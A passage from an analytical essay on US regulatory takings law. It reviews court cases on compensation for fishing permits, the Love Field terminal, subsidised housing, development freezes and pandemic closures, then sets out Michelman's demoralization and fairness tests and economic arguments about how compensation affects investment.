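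The Court of Federal Claims awarded the company $37,275,952.67 for losing the use of its ship for 20 months. The trial judge thought all three Penn Central factors favoured the company, partly because the law was retroactive and targeted it. The Federal Circuit reversed the award in *American Pelagic Fishing Company, L.P. v. United States* (2004) without weighing these factors. It held that a court must first ask whether the claimant had a property right that government could take, and that this company had none.

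The court reasoned that the permits were not property because the company could not sell or transfer them, they gave it no exclusive right to the fish, and the government could revoke them. The company replied that it owned the ship, and that owning a fishing vessel includes a right to fish with it. The court disagreed because a 1976 statute had put fishing within 200 nautical miles of the coast under federal control, 20 years before the hull was bought. Even the fishermen whom Congress left alone had no right to continue and merely enjoyed "a use of their property that the government chose not to disturb".

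How deliberately Congress targeted a claimant makes no difference if the claimant has no property right. The Federal Circuit applied similar reasoning in 1993, when it rejected a claim by an importer of semi-automatic rifles whose permits the government had revoked. In 2023 it followed its own fishing decisions in a dispute over the vessel *America's Finest*. According to the legal blog Inverse Condemnation, Congress had granted a waiver that let the ship work in a federal fishing area but limited how much of certain fish it could catch. The owners said the limits devalued their licences and vessels. The court again held that fishing permits are privileges the government can revoke.

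The reasoning is strongest where the owner needed the government's permission before investing, and weaker where a business was lawful without a permit until government forbade it. But the court also looked beyond permits, repeating the Supreme Court's warning that new rules may make commercial goods worthless and suggesting that owners of such goods may have lower expectations than owners of land.

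### A private terminal at Love Field

A firm can lose a compensation claim even when its property right is undisputed. The city of Dallas owns an airport called Love Field. From 1980 a federal law, the Wright Amendment, restricted most flights on larger planes there to Texas and neighbouring states, in order to help the newer Dallas/Fort Worth airport grow. Two companies with common owners leased part of Love Field, and one of them built a six-gate terminal that opened in 2000. The first airline to use it stopped flying after eight months. Another left in May 2001, and no airline would lease the gates after that.

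In 2006 Congress asked Dallas and Fort Worth to propose a solution to the long dispute over Love Field. The two cities reached an agreement with the Dallas/Fort Worth airport authority, Southwest Airlines and American Airlines. The flight restrictions would end after eight years, the number of gates would fall from 32 to 20, and all 20 would be in Dallas's terminal. Dallas agreed to acquire the private terminal and demolish its gates. The private terminal's owners were not party to the agreement. That October, Congress passed a law that ordered the cut to 20 gates and barred federal aviation officials from acting against the agreement.

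The Court of Federal Claims decided that the law had taken both the leases and the building, and awarded $133.5 million plus interest. The Federal Circuit reversed the award in *Love Terminal Partners, L.P. v. United States* (2018). It assumed that the law had effectively barred the owners from using their terminal for passenger flights, but still found no taking.

The court considered each government action in the owners' complaint separately. It treated keeping the old flight restrictions in force for eight more years as inaction, for which the government owes no compensation. Any challenge to the restrictions themselves came too late, because the Tucker Act gives owners six years to sue and the restrictions dated from 1980. It also made no difference that the law helped Dallas and not the owners, because the government does not take one person's property merely by giving someone else a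 benefit.

The remaining issue was the loss of the gates. Under the old restrictions the terminal had earned too little even to cover the rent, and the court did not let the owners value it as though Congress had already lifted those restrictions. The Federalist Society's *Litigation Update*, which publicised a talk on the case while the owners were seeking a Supreme Court hearing, complained that the court had valued a $17 million building at zero because it had not yet earned a positive cash flow.

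This objection is partly fair, since new businesses often lose money and investors still pay for them, but this terminal had stood without an airline for five years. The Federalist Society also described the government as taking the terminal through eminent domain. According to the court, however, one of the companies stopped paying rent in 2008, and Dallas evicted that company and demolished the terminal the following year.

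The most troubling part is how the law came about. Two established airlines helped negotiate a deal that removed a rival terminal, and Congress gave the deal legal force. If being singled out should ever count strongly in an owner's favor, it probably should here. But the court asked what the owners had lost and what they could reasonably have expected, and its answers did not depend on who had arranged the loss.

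### Owners with a written right to leave

In 2003, in an earlier round of the litigation over subsidised housing, the Federal Circuit ordered the government to pay the owners. They had 40-year federally insured mortgages, which they could repay after 20 years to escape federal limits on rent. As many owners approached the 20-year point, Congress passed laws in 1988 and 1990 that largely blocked early repayment. It restored the right in 1996.

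In Cienega Gardens v. United States (2003), the court awarded about $3 million to four owners whose claims served as test cases. It found that the restrictions had cut the annual return on their investment to about 0.3%, roughly 96% below the 8.5% or so they could have earned elsewhere. It also thought Congress had made a few owners bear the cost of low-income housing when taxpayers as a whole should have borne it, and this singling out clearly helped the owners' case.

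These owners worked under heavy federal regulation, as American Pelagic and Allied-General did, but their mortgage documents gave them a definite right to repay on a set date, and federal rules confirmed it. Without that right they would probably not have joined the programme. The owners had lost an earlier claim that the government had broken a contract, because the mortgages were with private lenders, but their right to repay was still property.

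The victory has been hard to repeat. Since 2007, the Federal Circuit has required judges to measure the loss against the whole property, which makes a few years of poor returns look much smaller.

### Temporary freezes

In First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles (1987), the Supreme Court held that if a regulation is a taking, government must pay for the period when it applied, even if it later withdraws the regulation. A flood had destroyed a church's campground in a canyon, and the county then banned building there. The Court rejected California's rule, which let an owner in this position have the ban struck down but not claim money for the time it had been in force.

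The Justices only assumed, for the sake of argument, that the ban was a taking, and their ruling did not cover ordinary delays such as the wait for a building permit. When the case returned to California, the state court found no taking, because the ban was temporary and protected people from floods. The church therefore received no money, despite its win in the Supreme Court.

Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency (2002) addressed when a freeze is a taking. The agency had stopped almost all building on environmentally sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a regional plan. The freeze affected hundreds of landowners, who argued that the total wipeout rule applied because their land had no use during those months.

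The Court rejected this by six votes to three. It would not treat 32 months as a separate piece of property, for the same reason that it had refused to separate the air above Grand Central from the station below. Courts should instead judge a freeze under the Penn Central test and consider its length as one factor, but the owners had not pursued a claim under that test. The majority worried that a duty to pay for every delay would push officials into hasty decisions.

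The majority suggested that a freeze of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism". It declined to make this a rule because the trial court had found that the agency reasonably needed the 32 months. In dissent, Chief Justice Rehnquist counted nearly six years without building, because a court order had followed the agency's freezes. He thought the owners were in the same position as if the government had taken a lease on their land. Harlan had made essentially the same argument about the gold mines.

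The Court also said that a temporary ban on development carries less risk of singling out individual owners. A planning freeze covers everyone in an area and protects each owner from neighbours who might rush to build before the new rules arrive. When a suspension order covers only one firm, its competitors can keep operating and may take its customers while it waits. The suspended firm can fairly argue that one of the Court's reasons for tolerating freezes does not apply to it, but it would still have to show a heavy loss and a reasonable expectation under the Penn Central test.

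### The pandemic

The business closures of 2020 led to many takings claims, and the owners almost always lost. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court rejected one in April 2020, within weeks of the governor's order to close businesses that were not "life-sustaining". The court relied on *Tahoe-Sierra* and on the fact that the order was temporary and meant to protect lives. In 2022 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit rejected a claim by a tanning salon that the city of Columbus, Mississippi, had closed for several weeks.

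Some owners never got a ruling on whether there had been a taking. In 2022, the Sixth Circuit dismissed a suit by Michigan bowling alleys and roller-skating rinks because states are generally immune from takings suits for money in federal court. Owners who want money from a state usually have to sue in that state's courts.

These cases are weak evidence of how courts would treat an order against one firm, because the closures applied to whole sectors and mostly lasted weeks or months, and judges were reluctant to second-guess officials in an emergency. They do suggest that a short safety closure is very unlikely to lead to compensation.

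Landlords have done better because they could argue that the government had kept other people on their property. For that reason, the Federal Circuit in *Darby Development* let landlords pursue a physical taking claim over the CDC's eviction moratorium, though they still had to prove the taking and their losses in the trial court.

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether an eviction ban can be a physical taking. The Eighth Circuit allowed such a claim against Minnesota's ban to proceed in 2022, but the Ninth Circuit rejected one against Los Angeles's ban. The Supreme Court declined to hear the Los Angeles case in June 2025, with Justices Thomas and Gorsuch dissenting.

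### Why most claims failed

The claims against the federal government compare as follows.

| Case | Sum at stake | Result for the owners | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pewee Coal (1951) | $2,241 | Won | Government took possession |
| Central Eureka (1958) | $30–60 million | Lost on appeal | Restriction on use, without possession |
| Allied-General (1988) | $500 million | Lost | No reasonable expectation of a licence |
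| Cienega Gardens (2003) | About $3 million | Won on appeal | Definite right to leave, and a 96% fall in returns |
| American Pelagic (2004) | $37.3 million | Lost on appeal | No property right to fish |
| Love Terminal (2018) | $133.5 million | Lost on appeal | No proven loss or reasonable expectation |
| Darby Development (2024) | Over $50 billion for all landlords, on the dissenting judge's estimate | Claim revived | Tenants stayed against the owners' will |

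Owners have succeeded when government occupied their property or kept someone else on it, or when it cancelled a definite right they had relied on. They have usually failed when they depended on a permission that government had never promised to give or continue. Neither the size of the claim nor the degree of targeting explains the results. The law that stopped the *Atlantic Star* affected one ship, while the eviction halt covered landlords across the country, yet only the landlords' claim survived.

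Trial judges have been more receptive to owners' claims than appeal judges. In *Central Eureka*, *American Pelagic* and *Love Terminal*, the trial court found a taking after examining in detail what had happened to the owner. The higher court reversed on a question of law or on how to define and measure the loss. A targeted firm may therefore win at first and gain some leverage in settlement talks, but it cannot count on keeping the award. Settlements rarely appear in the law reports, so the published cases may somewhat understate how often owners receive some payment.

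Because courts focus on expectations, they can say that owners in a closely regulated industry should have expected more regulation. Each intervention therefore makes it easier for government to avoid paying for the next one. The Supreme Court resisted part of this reasoning in *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), when it held that buying land after a restriction took effect does not automatically defeat a claim. But the decision in *American Pelagic* three years later still relied on a statute that was older than the owner's investment. The housing owners avoided the problem only because they had their right in writing before they built. Allied-General's years of official encouragement did not help it in court.

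## What did Michelman argue about demoralization and fairness?

The courts that ruled against these owners mostly asked what the owner had a right to expect. In 1967, Frank Michelman, a Harvard law professor, had asked a more basic question about what a society gains by compensating anyone. He examined the four tests that judges then used: whether government had occupied the property, how much the owner had lost, whether the public gained more than the owner lost, and whether the owner had been harming others. He thought none of them worked as a general rule.

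Michelman's objection to the third test, which compares the public's gain with the firm's loss, matters most for safety orders. The comparison shows whether government should act, but not who should bear the cost. If it also settled compensation, the results would be absurd. The public would have to spend almost its whole gain on compensating the losers when a measure barely benefited it, but could keep all of the gain and leave the losers with nothing when the gain was enormous.

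### Theories of property that don't settle the question

Michelman next asked why societies have private property, hoping the reason would show which losses call for compensation, but most of the standard answers did not help.

One answer, based on desert, comes from a reading of John Locke on which people who mix their labour with natural resources ought to own the product. Taken seriously, this would require payment whenever government reduced the value of what someone had earned. Anyone who accepts, as American law does, that some of these losses will go unpaid can't use the theory to decide which ones.

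A second answer is that property supports personality, because people need lasting control over some things to lead a coherent life, and losing a possession can feel like losing part of oneself. This is a reason for a society not to interrupt owners so often that nobody can plan, but it doesn't help in choosing between one interruption and another. Michelman also doubted that it applied at all where government had not trespassed.

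Michelman called a third group of theories "social functionary" theories, in which owners look after resources for everyone's benefit. Aristotle thought that people neglect what they don't own, and early Christian writers thought that they would quarrel over it. On this view an owner is rather like an official. Society needs someone to run the factory, but it has no reason to care whether that person stays rich. Michelman noted that under these theories it would not matter even if a regulation abolished an existing business.

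### What Hume and Bentham add

Michelman drew on David Hume and Jeremy Bentham, who both connected property with the fear of losing it. Hume thought people had learned to leave one another's possessions alone because they could not otherwise live together. Over time this became a habit of mind. Someone who sees a majority exploit a few owners therefore feels uneasy immediately, without working out why.

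Bentham described property as the expectation that the present rules will continue. He believed that people work hard and invest freely only if they can count on keeping a substantial share of what they produce. An unexpected redistribution disappoints the people who lose by it and leads everyone else to think that government may do it again.

By this argument alone, every uncompensated loss would be wrong, but Michelman pointed out that Bentham valued security only as a means to greater total welfare. Government can also increase welfare by changing how people use resources, and it could never trace and value every loss that results. A consistent follower of Bentham should therefore want government to pay when, and only when, refusing would be seriously demoralising.

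### Efficiency gains, demoralization costs and settlement costs

Michelman turned this into a calculation with three quantities, shortened here to E, D and S.

*Efficiency gains* (E) are a measure's benefits minus the losses it causes. The benefits are the most that the gainers would pay to have the measure, and the losses are the least that the losers would accept to agree to it. If the public would pay at most $300 million to have a plant closed and its owner would want at least $200 million to agree, E is $100 million.

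*Demoralization costs* (D) arise if the government does not pay compensation, and they have two parts. The first is the distress that losers and their sympathisers feel when they realise no compensation is coming, measured as the sum of money that would offset it. The second is the present value of future production lost because those people, and others who fear similar treatment, are demoralised. Production may fall because of weaker incentives or social unrest.

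*Settlement costs* (S) are the time, effort and resources needed, if government does pay, to reach settlements that avoid the demoralization. Michelman included the cost of settling with everyone whose claim officials could not easily distinguish from the original claim, even if a different measure had caused the loss.

S includes the cost of arranging compensation but not the compensation itself. Moving $200 million from taxpayers to the plant's owner makes one side poorer and the other richer by the same amount, so the transfer doesn't change the total. Michelman recognised that the taxes needed to pay a very large bill could destabilise the economy, but he left this out of the formula.

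Michelman argued that government should abandon a measure if its efficiency gains are smaller than both its demoralization costs, which result from leaving the losers uncompensated, and its settlement costs, which are the time, effort and resources needed to arrange compensation. Otherwise, government should compensate the losers if settlement costs are lower than demoralization costs, and not compensate them if settlement costs are higher.

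Three hypothetical cases show how the rule works. The figures are invented and could be in millions of dollars.

| Hypothetical | E | D | S | Net gain if government pays (E − S) | Net gain if it doesn't (E − D) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One firm closed | 100 | 30 | 10 | 90 | 70 | Pay |
| 2. A rule touching a million users | 100 | 5 | 50 | 50 | 95 | Do not pay |
| 3. A weak measure | 8 | 30 | 10 | −2 | −22 | Abandon |

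In the first case, a regulator closes a single plant. The closure alarms other owners, and the only claimant has accounts that show its losses, so paying compensation is cheaper than refusing it. That would still be true if closing the plant were worth 10,000 instead of 100, because E determines whether to act, not who bears the loss.

In the second case, a rule makes a million people give up a minor feature of a product. Each is mildly annoyed, and finding out what each has lost would use up half the gain. The third case has the same D and S as the first, but the measure achieves so little that it would leave society slightly worse off even with payment.

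D is hard to estimate, yet it can decide the outcome. If it were 8 in the first case instead of 30, the government should not pay. Michelman saw no use in asking the claimants, who may not know how demoralised they will be and have reason to exaggerate. Officials would have to estimate how ordinary, reasonably well-informed people would react. That leaves a lot of room for judgement, even though the rule looks exact.

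### Why singling out matters

People go on working and investing even though earthquakes and epidemics can ruin them, and society has no general duty to compensate them for such losses. If the purpose of compensation is to protect morale, then compensating people for losses that government causes assumes that these losses damage morale more than equally large accidents do. Michelman thought this assumption had only one possible defence, which is that people can insure against random losses and then stop worrying about them, whereas a majority chooses whom to burden. Those who might be next keep worrying, and they protect themselves with time and money they could have used productively.

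He offered no evidence for this. He said that anyone who defends existing practice on grounds of total welfare must believe it, but he left open whether it was true.

If people find deliberate losses more demoralizing than accidental ones, singling out a firm raises demoralization costs. When government closes one firm by name, everyone can see who lost, who made the decision and who benefited, so nobody can blame the loss on bad luck. Michelman suggested that a special rule for deliberate public losses may serve to prevent the many from exploiting "the selected or identified few", a risk that accidents do not pose.

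Singling out also tends to lower settlement costs (S), because government can negotiate with one firm in a way that it can't with a million users. Michelman considers a claim more compelling the clearer it is that the claimant's injury differs from everyone else's and can be measured objectively.

Neither effect is certain. Experts could argue for years over the value of a firm whose main product has never been on sale. Its suppliers and staff may also claim compensation, and if officials can't explain why the firm deserves payment and those claimants don't, the cost of handling their claims also counts towards settlement costs (S).

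Demoralization costs may also be lower than they look if the firm is powerful. Michelman asked whether the people who bore a burden had enough influence to get something in return. His example was a law that made railways pay for new crossings when road traffic grew. The law seemed unfair, but he thought it might be tolerable if the railways had effective lobbyists and influence over a good number of legislators.

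A claim to compensation is also stronger when a measure's benefits are doubtful, because payment reassures people that the public really values the result and isn't just helping itself to someone's property. The claim is weaker when a measure restricts many owners for one another's benefit, as residential zoning does, because each has less reason to feel exploited.

### Distress and lost production

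Demoralization costs include distress as well as the effect on investment. Suppose that the 30 in the first hypothetical consists of 12 for distress and 18 for lost production. If the closure discouraged no production, D would fall to 12, and government should still pay because S is 10. If the distress were worth only 6, it would not justify payment without the lost production.

Michelman included in his formula the claim that uncompensated losses discourage investment, but he took the idea from Bentham and did not test it. He also said that he was not arguing for utilitarian ethics, the view that the right policy is the one that produces the most total welfare.

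Later readers gave more weight to the economics. Harvard's *Legal Theory*, a teaching text, traces the economic analysis of takings law to the 1967 article and presents the calculation as one a judge might plausibly adopt. *Compensation for Takings*, an economic analysis, treats payment as insurance for investors against changes in regulation. That approach does not center on distress or resentment, and it also underlies the economists' case for paying nothing.

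In *Ethics, Economics, and the Law of Property*, first published in 1982, Michelman (2003) cast doubt on the link between insecurity and lower production. He disputed the belief that private property must be more efficient than other systems simply because people are rational. He did not discuss the rule for compensation again in this essay.

One of Michelman's examples is a farmer who expects thieves to take half of every crop. The farmer may plant less, as is usually assumed, because work now brings a smaller reward. But the farmer also becomes poorer and may work harder to make up for it. A farmer who wants to keep 100 sacks of grain and expects to lose half might plant enough for 200, doubling total output. Rationality alone doesn't determine which effect is stronger. Michelman concluded that beliefs about such matters rest partly on moral conviction, even when people state them as facts.

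This weakens the second part of D. Insecurity may still reduce production, but that claim needs evidence. The farmer is also an imperfect model for a company's investors, who can more easily move their money to another industry or country. The first part of D is unaffected, because people can be distressed by unfair treatment and still work just as hard.

### The fairness test

Michelman thought many people would see compensation as a matter of justice, whatever its effect on total welfare. He developed a second test for them from early essays by the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls imagined people agreeing on principles for judging their institutions when nobody could claim a particular position in advance, so each would have to allow for ending up in the worst one. They would start from equal treatment and accept an inequality only if they could expect it to benefit everyone, including whoever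 did worst under it.

Equal treatment would mean compensating everyone who bears more than an equal share of a measure's cost. A less generous practice is fair only if it should work out better for each person in the long run, including those it leaves unpaid. Under a strict duty to pay, the cost of settling claims may stop useful projects, and everyone then misses the benefits. Under a looser duty, an owner may suffer a heavy loss that outweighs any share in those benefits. Refusing compensation is fair if the disappointed owner ought to be able to see that the refusal is part of a consistent practice that carries less long-run risk for people in the same position.

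Suppose a town with 100 shopkeepers will repair its streets 50 times over a generation. Each repair is worth $200 to every shopkeeper, or $20,000 in all, and costs one of them $2,000 in lost trade. Sorting out the claims from each repair would cost $25,000, so if the town had to compensate shopkeepers, it would make no repairs. Without compensation, each shopkeeper gains $10,000 over the generation, before any lost trade. Even one who loses trade twice is still $6,000 better off, and so has no good complaint.

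Now suppose the town permanently closes one shop for a project worth $1,000 to each shopkeeper. The owner loses $50,000, and proving the loss would cost only $1,000. The repairs and the new project together bring this owner $11,000, which leaves a loss of $39,000. Refusing this claim is unfair because routinely refusing such claims would expose every shopkeeper to ruin while saving very little.

Michelman's fairness test excludes effects on incentives. He thought these effects would differ little between two practices that both leave many unexpected losses uncompensated. He also thought it circular to call a practice unfair merely because other people would not see that it was fair. An owner can therefore have a fairness claim even if leaving the loss uncompensated would not lead anyone else to invest less.

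### Where the two tests disagree

The tests usually give the same answer, because both favour payment when the loss is large and concentrated and the claim is cheap to settle. Michelman's main example of a conflict between them is a small hunting and fishing camp in a wilderness area. Conservation officials ban travel across the area, first by air and then by land, so nobody can reach the camp and its owner has to close it.

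Fairness clearly requires payment here, but an official who cared only about total welfare might refuse. Paying could encourage many other claims about lost access, which would raise settlement costs (S). The case is also unusual and unlikely to attract attention, so the official could keep demoralization costs (D) low by keeping it quiet. The fairness and welfare tests disagree less if officials must assume that the public will learn of their decisions and understand them. The welfare test still has a weakness, because it can make an owner's claim depend on how much publicity the loss receives.

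The tests can also disagree in the other direction. A pipe that the government lays under someone's land may do almost no economic harm but still outrage the owner. That outrage counts under the demoralization test and may justify payment. The fairness test is based on the judgment of imagined patient, reasonable people, who would care about the size of a loss and not about whether officials had entered the property. By that standard, a firm that loses its main business has a much better claim than a landlord who has to accept a cable box.

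Michelman used the first test to explain why courts look at the share of a property's value that a rule destroys. He suggested that people think of themselves as owning separate things, and that losing one entirely may hurt more than an equal fall in their total wealth. He admitted that this last assumption was open to doubt, but it would explain why zoning laws usually let an existing business continue while stopping a neighbour from opening a similar one, even if a ban would reduce the market value of both properties equally.

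He therefore thought the real question was whether a measure had destroyed a "distinctly perceived, sharply crystallized, investment-backed expectation". The Supreme Court adopted the idea in the Grand Central case 11 years later, but combined it with a focus on the property as a whole. The difference matters for a firm whose banned product made up a fifth of its value, because on Michelman's account the product looks like a separate thing that the firm has lost entirely.

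### Owners who had warning

Some losses require no compensation under either test because the owner knowingly took the risk. Michelman described someone who buys scenic land beside a highway while the public is debating whether to ban building there. The price should already reflect the possibility of a ban, so the buyer gets what they paid for. Government can also announce in advance that it may take back certain benefits, as with liquor licences. People still seek the licences, so the warning has not destroyed the incentive to invest.

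This supports the results in cases such as the nuclear reprocessing plant, but Michelman set limits. The warning has to cover a narrow and clearly described class of property, since a warning that covered all land might do intolerable damage to production. Officials also have to follow the rule in practice, because it gives little warning if they grant exceptions to everyone who asks. He also saw that judges might reason in a circle by refusing payment on the ground that the owner should have expected the refusal.

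Michelman was wary of warnings that officials issue to save money. In one of his examples, an official with no power to restrict building wants to keep land cheap for a future highway. For ten years the official reminds anyone who thinks of building there about the road, without offering to buy the land. Michelman thought the argument from prior warning needed careful handling in such a case. The same caution seems right when officials hint for years that they may close an industry and later cite the hints as a reason not to pay compensation.

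### What courts and legislatures can do

Michelman doubted courts partly because judges can't see everything that bears on whether a loss is fair. Fairness depends partly on what else the owner has gained or lost through politics, including through private bargains between legislators. Judges also decide by general rules, so they worry that paying one sympathetic owner will commit them to paying thousands of others. Michelman expected their mistakes to leave too many owners unpaid.

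Michelman therefore suggested a limited rule under which courts would order payment if government had physically occupied the property, or had almost completely destroyed a definite value that was not an obvious gamble from the start. He believed this rule already described most court decisions reasonably well. He also said it would deny payment in some cases where fairness required it, and that legislatures and officials had a duty to deal with those cases.

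Legislatures have more options because they are not limited to full compensation or nothing. Suppose that demoralization costs are 40 and that full settlements would cost 50 to arrange. If those were the only options, government should not pay. But if a flat payment to each loser costs only 5 to administer and reduces demoralization costs to 10, the total cost falls to 15.

Congress had already done something like this for people displaced by urban renewal projects. Courts usually gave tenants nothing and did not pay for a business's lost goodwill, which is hard to value. Congress provided moving expenses and gave some small businesses a fixed $2,500 without requiring proof of loss. Michelman also pointed to private bills, which let a legislature pay one claimant without creating a rule for everyone else.

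The danger is that legislators will treat compensation as a technical matter for the courts, while judges assume the responsible officials have already considered whether it is fair not to pay. Michelman imagined a planner choosing a route for a new highway through a city. A tunnel would be very expensive, and a route through a university would mean a large compensation bill. A route through modest homes looks cheap, but only because the law doesn't compensate tenants for much of what they would lose. He thought the planner had a duty to count those losses too.

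The wartime closure of gold mines shows a weakness in Michelman's reliance on legislatures. By his reasoning, the few owners whose mines the order closed had a strong claim, yet Congress never voted to pay them. By contrast, the rental assistance it approved during the eviction halt helped millions of tenants as well as their landlords. A legislature can compensate a firm that would lose in court, but the firms it singles out may have too few votes to persuade it to.

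## Does refusing to pay deter investment, or does paying encourage too much?

Michelman counted discouraged investment among the harms of refusing to pay, but economists later pointed out that investment can also be too high. If a product may turn out to be dangerous, it is useful for firms to hesitate before spending billions on it, and a promise of compensation removes much of their reason to hesitate. Whether too little investment or too much is worse depends largely on how well one expects government to behave.

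### Why full payment leads to too much building

*Moral hazard* is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984) applied this idea to compensation in *The Taking of Land*. They found that full compensation is inefficient, and paying nothing is efficient, if the government's decision to take land does not depend on how the owner uses it.

Suppose a firm can spend $10 billion on a project that will be worth $12 billion if government allows it and nothing if government bans it. There is a 30% chance that the project will prove dangerous enough to justify a ban. The expected return is 70% of $12 billion, or $8.4 billion, which is less than the project costs. The firm should not build it, but its decision will depend on how much compensation government has promised in the event of a ban.

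| Promised payment after a ban | Firm's expected return | Firm's expected profit from building | Expected cost to taxpayers | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $8.4 billion | −$1.6 billion | $0 | −$1.6 billion |
| The $10 billion spent | $11.4 billion | $1.4 billion | $3.0 billion | −$1.6 billion |
| The $12 billion lost | $12.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $3.6 billion | −$1.6 billion |

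Building the project loses $1.6 billion on average, regardless of how much compensation the government has promised. But a firm that expects full compensation will build, because it makes a $2 billion profit whether or not the government restricts the project. Any promise above about $5.3 billion makes building profitable for the firm.

Miceli and Segerson (2007) set out the general result in *Private Property, Public Use, and Just Compensation*, a survey of this literature. Let *V(x)* be the value of a property after its owner has invested *x*, and let *p* be the chance that government takes it. The owner's investment does not affect what the public gains from the taking, so the best investment maximises (1 − *p*)*V(x)* − *x*. An owner who expects compensation of *C(x)* instead maximises (1 − *p*)*V(x)* + *pC(x)* − *x*. The owner invests the best amount only if *C* does not rise with *x*.

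The problem is therefore payment that grows with the investment. A fixed sum, including zero, does not distort the decision. If the firm in the example would receive $2 billion after a ban whether or not it had built anything, building would still leave it $1.6 billion worse off than not building, so it would stay out.

### When government ignores the loss

So far, every ban has been justified. Now suppose the government can ban the finished project for a benefit of only $5 billion. The firm would lose $12 billion, so society would be $7 billion worse off. A government that pays no compensation may impose the ban anyway because it counts the benefit and overlooks the firm's loss, which economists call *fiscal illusion*. If it had to pay the firm $12 billion, it probably wouldn't impose the ban. Blume and his co-authors accepted that compensation might be necessary for this reason.

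Investors who expect such behaviour will avoid good projects too. If the chance of a justified ban is only 5%, the project has an expected return of $11.4 billion and is worth building. If investors also see a 30% chance of an unjustified ban, the expected return falls to 65% of $12 billion, or $7.8 billion. They won't invest, and society loses a project that would have made $1.4 billion on average under a sensible government.

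This is the best economic argument for paying, but it depends on how officials respond to costs and benefits. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, objected that government does not usually collect the benefits of its actions either. Making it bear all of the costs could therefore make it too cautious. An agency that prevents $15 billion of harm does not receive $15 billion, so if it must find $12 billion in its budget to compensate the firm, it may leave a dangerous product on sale.

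### Building more, or sooner, to avoid a ban

Refusing to pay can also cause overinvestment. If the government weighs the benefit of a ban against the value it would destroy, a firm can make a ban less likely by making its project more valuable. Suppose a ban would be worth $12.5 billion and the firm's project is worth $12 billion. By spending another $1 billion, the firm can raise the project's value to $12.6 billion. The spending is wasteful because it adds only $600 million in value, but it saves the whole project by preventing the ban. A firm that expected to receive the project's full value after a ban would have no reason to do this.

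Miceli and Segerson noted that the government could solve both problems by paying a fixed amount, equal to what the property would have been worth if the owner had invested the efficient sum. Extra investment would not increase the payment, and the owner would have no need to protect the property by overbuilding. In practice, someone has to work out how much the firm ought to have spent, which is hard even for a plot of land with similar plots nearby and much harder for a new product.

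A firm may also rush to launch a project before the government can ban it. Suppose the project is worth $9 billion if the firm launches now and $12 billion if it waits, but there is a 30% chance that the government will forbid the later launch. Without compensation, waiting is worth $8.4 billion, so the firm launches now. If it expected more than $2 billion in compensation for a ban, it would wait. This matters for safety rules, because the firm may hurry to launch just when regulators most need time to study the product.

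### Paying part of the loss, or paying only for bad decisions

Paying part of the loss is a natural compromise if full payment makes owners careless and no payment makes government careless. William Fischel and Perry Shapiro developed this argument in 1989. They imagined owners choosing a compensation rule before anyone knew whose property government would take. The owners would want protection but would have to pay for it in taxes.

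Miceli and Segerson explain that the answer in this model depends on how the government decides what to take. If it takes property only when doing so benefits society overall, owners should choose no compensation. If it serves a majority whose property is safe, they should choose a payment between zero and full value.

In the example, only a payment between $5 billion and about $5.3 billion prevents both mistakes. It must exceed $5 billion to deter the unjustified ban, which is worth $5 billion, and stay below about $5.3 billion to discourage the firm from building when the chance of a justified ban is 30%. If the unjustified ban were worth $8 billion, deterring it would take more than $8 billion, and the firm would overbuild. No single percentage works in every case, and a legislature would have to choose one without knowing these figures.

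Benjamin Hermalin proposed two other rules in 1995. Under the first, government pays the owner the full value of the public's gain from taking the property. Under the second, a "buy-back" rule, government can take the property without paying, but the owner can keep it by paying government what the public would have gained. Suppose the buy-back rule applies to a firm whose project is worth $12 billion. If a ban is worth $5 billion to the public, the firm pays $5 billion and keeps the project. If the ban is worth $15 billion, the firm will not pay, and the project closes.

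Hermalin's first rule suits land better than dangerous products. A park can benefit the public regardless of what the owner has built on the site. A ban on a dangerous product has value only because the firm made the product, so paying the firm that value under the rule would reward it for creating the danger. If there were a 30% chance of a ban worth $15 billion, the firm would expect $12.9 billion from its project, so it would go ahead. The buy-back rule avoids this problem, but a regulator would find it hard to explain why a rich firm could pay to keep a dangerous product on sale.

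Miceli and Segerson (1994), in *Regulatory Takings*, proposed that government pay full compensation for an inefficient restriction, one that costs more than it is worth, and nothing for an efficient one. Government would then not impose the ban that brings $5 billion of benefits, because it would have to pay $12 billion, but it could impose the ban worth $15 billion without paying. Investors who understood this would expect only justified bans, and would build when the risk was 5% but not when it was 30%. If everyone behaved as the theory predicts, government would never have to pay.

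Miceli and Segerson thought their rule also explained some puzzling decisions. In 1987 the Supreme Court upheld a Pennsylvania law that, much like the one it had rejected in 1922, made coal companies leave coal in the ground to support the surface. By their account, coal had been immensely valuable in 1922 and the houses above it less so, but by the 1960s coal had many substitutes and people would pay more for housing. So perhaps only the second law was worth its cost.

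The explanation is ingenious, but a court applying the rule to a new product would face a much harder comparison. Government would owe the firm $12 billion if judges valued the benefit of a ban at $11 billion, but nothing if they valued it at $13 billion. In *Lingle* (2005), the Supreme Court moved away from judging whether regulations work. Kaplow raised a more basic objection, that if anyone can reliably identify bad restrictions, stopping them would be better than leaving them in force and compensating the losers. But he accepted that the prospect of having to pay might stop officials from imposing them.

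### Legal change as an ordinary business risk

Louis Kaplow, a law professor and economist at Harvard, made the strongest general case against payment in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986). He argued that uncertainty about what government will do is in many respects like any other uncertainty. A factory can lose its value because a rival invents something better, a river floods or a regulator bans its product. Since society mostly leaves losses from competition to the market, Kaplow thought the market should usually deal with losses from regulation too.

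He compared government relief with relief for floods. If the public pays for flood damage, people build too much beside rivers. Private insurers can avoid this by charging more for a bigger building or a riskier site. In the running example, a fair premium for $12 billion of cover against a 30% risk is $3.6 billion. The firm would then spend $13.6 billion to be sure of $12 billion, so it would not build. Government compensation provides the same cover without charging the firm a premium.

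Kaplow argues that partial payment does not solve the problem. If government covers half of every loss, owners can insure the other half privately, and the insurer's premium will reflect only the half it covers. Neither owners nor insurers then take account of the government's share. Kaplow's *Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action* reaches the same conclusion with a formal model, even where private insurance creates some moral hazard.

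His argument also applies to gains. A government that compensated a banned firm but let rivals keep their profits from the firm's former customers would treat the risks of legal change unevenly.

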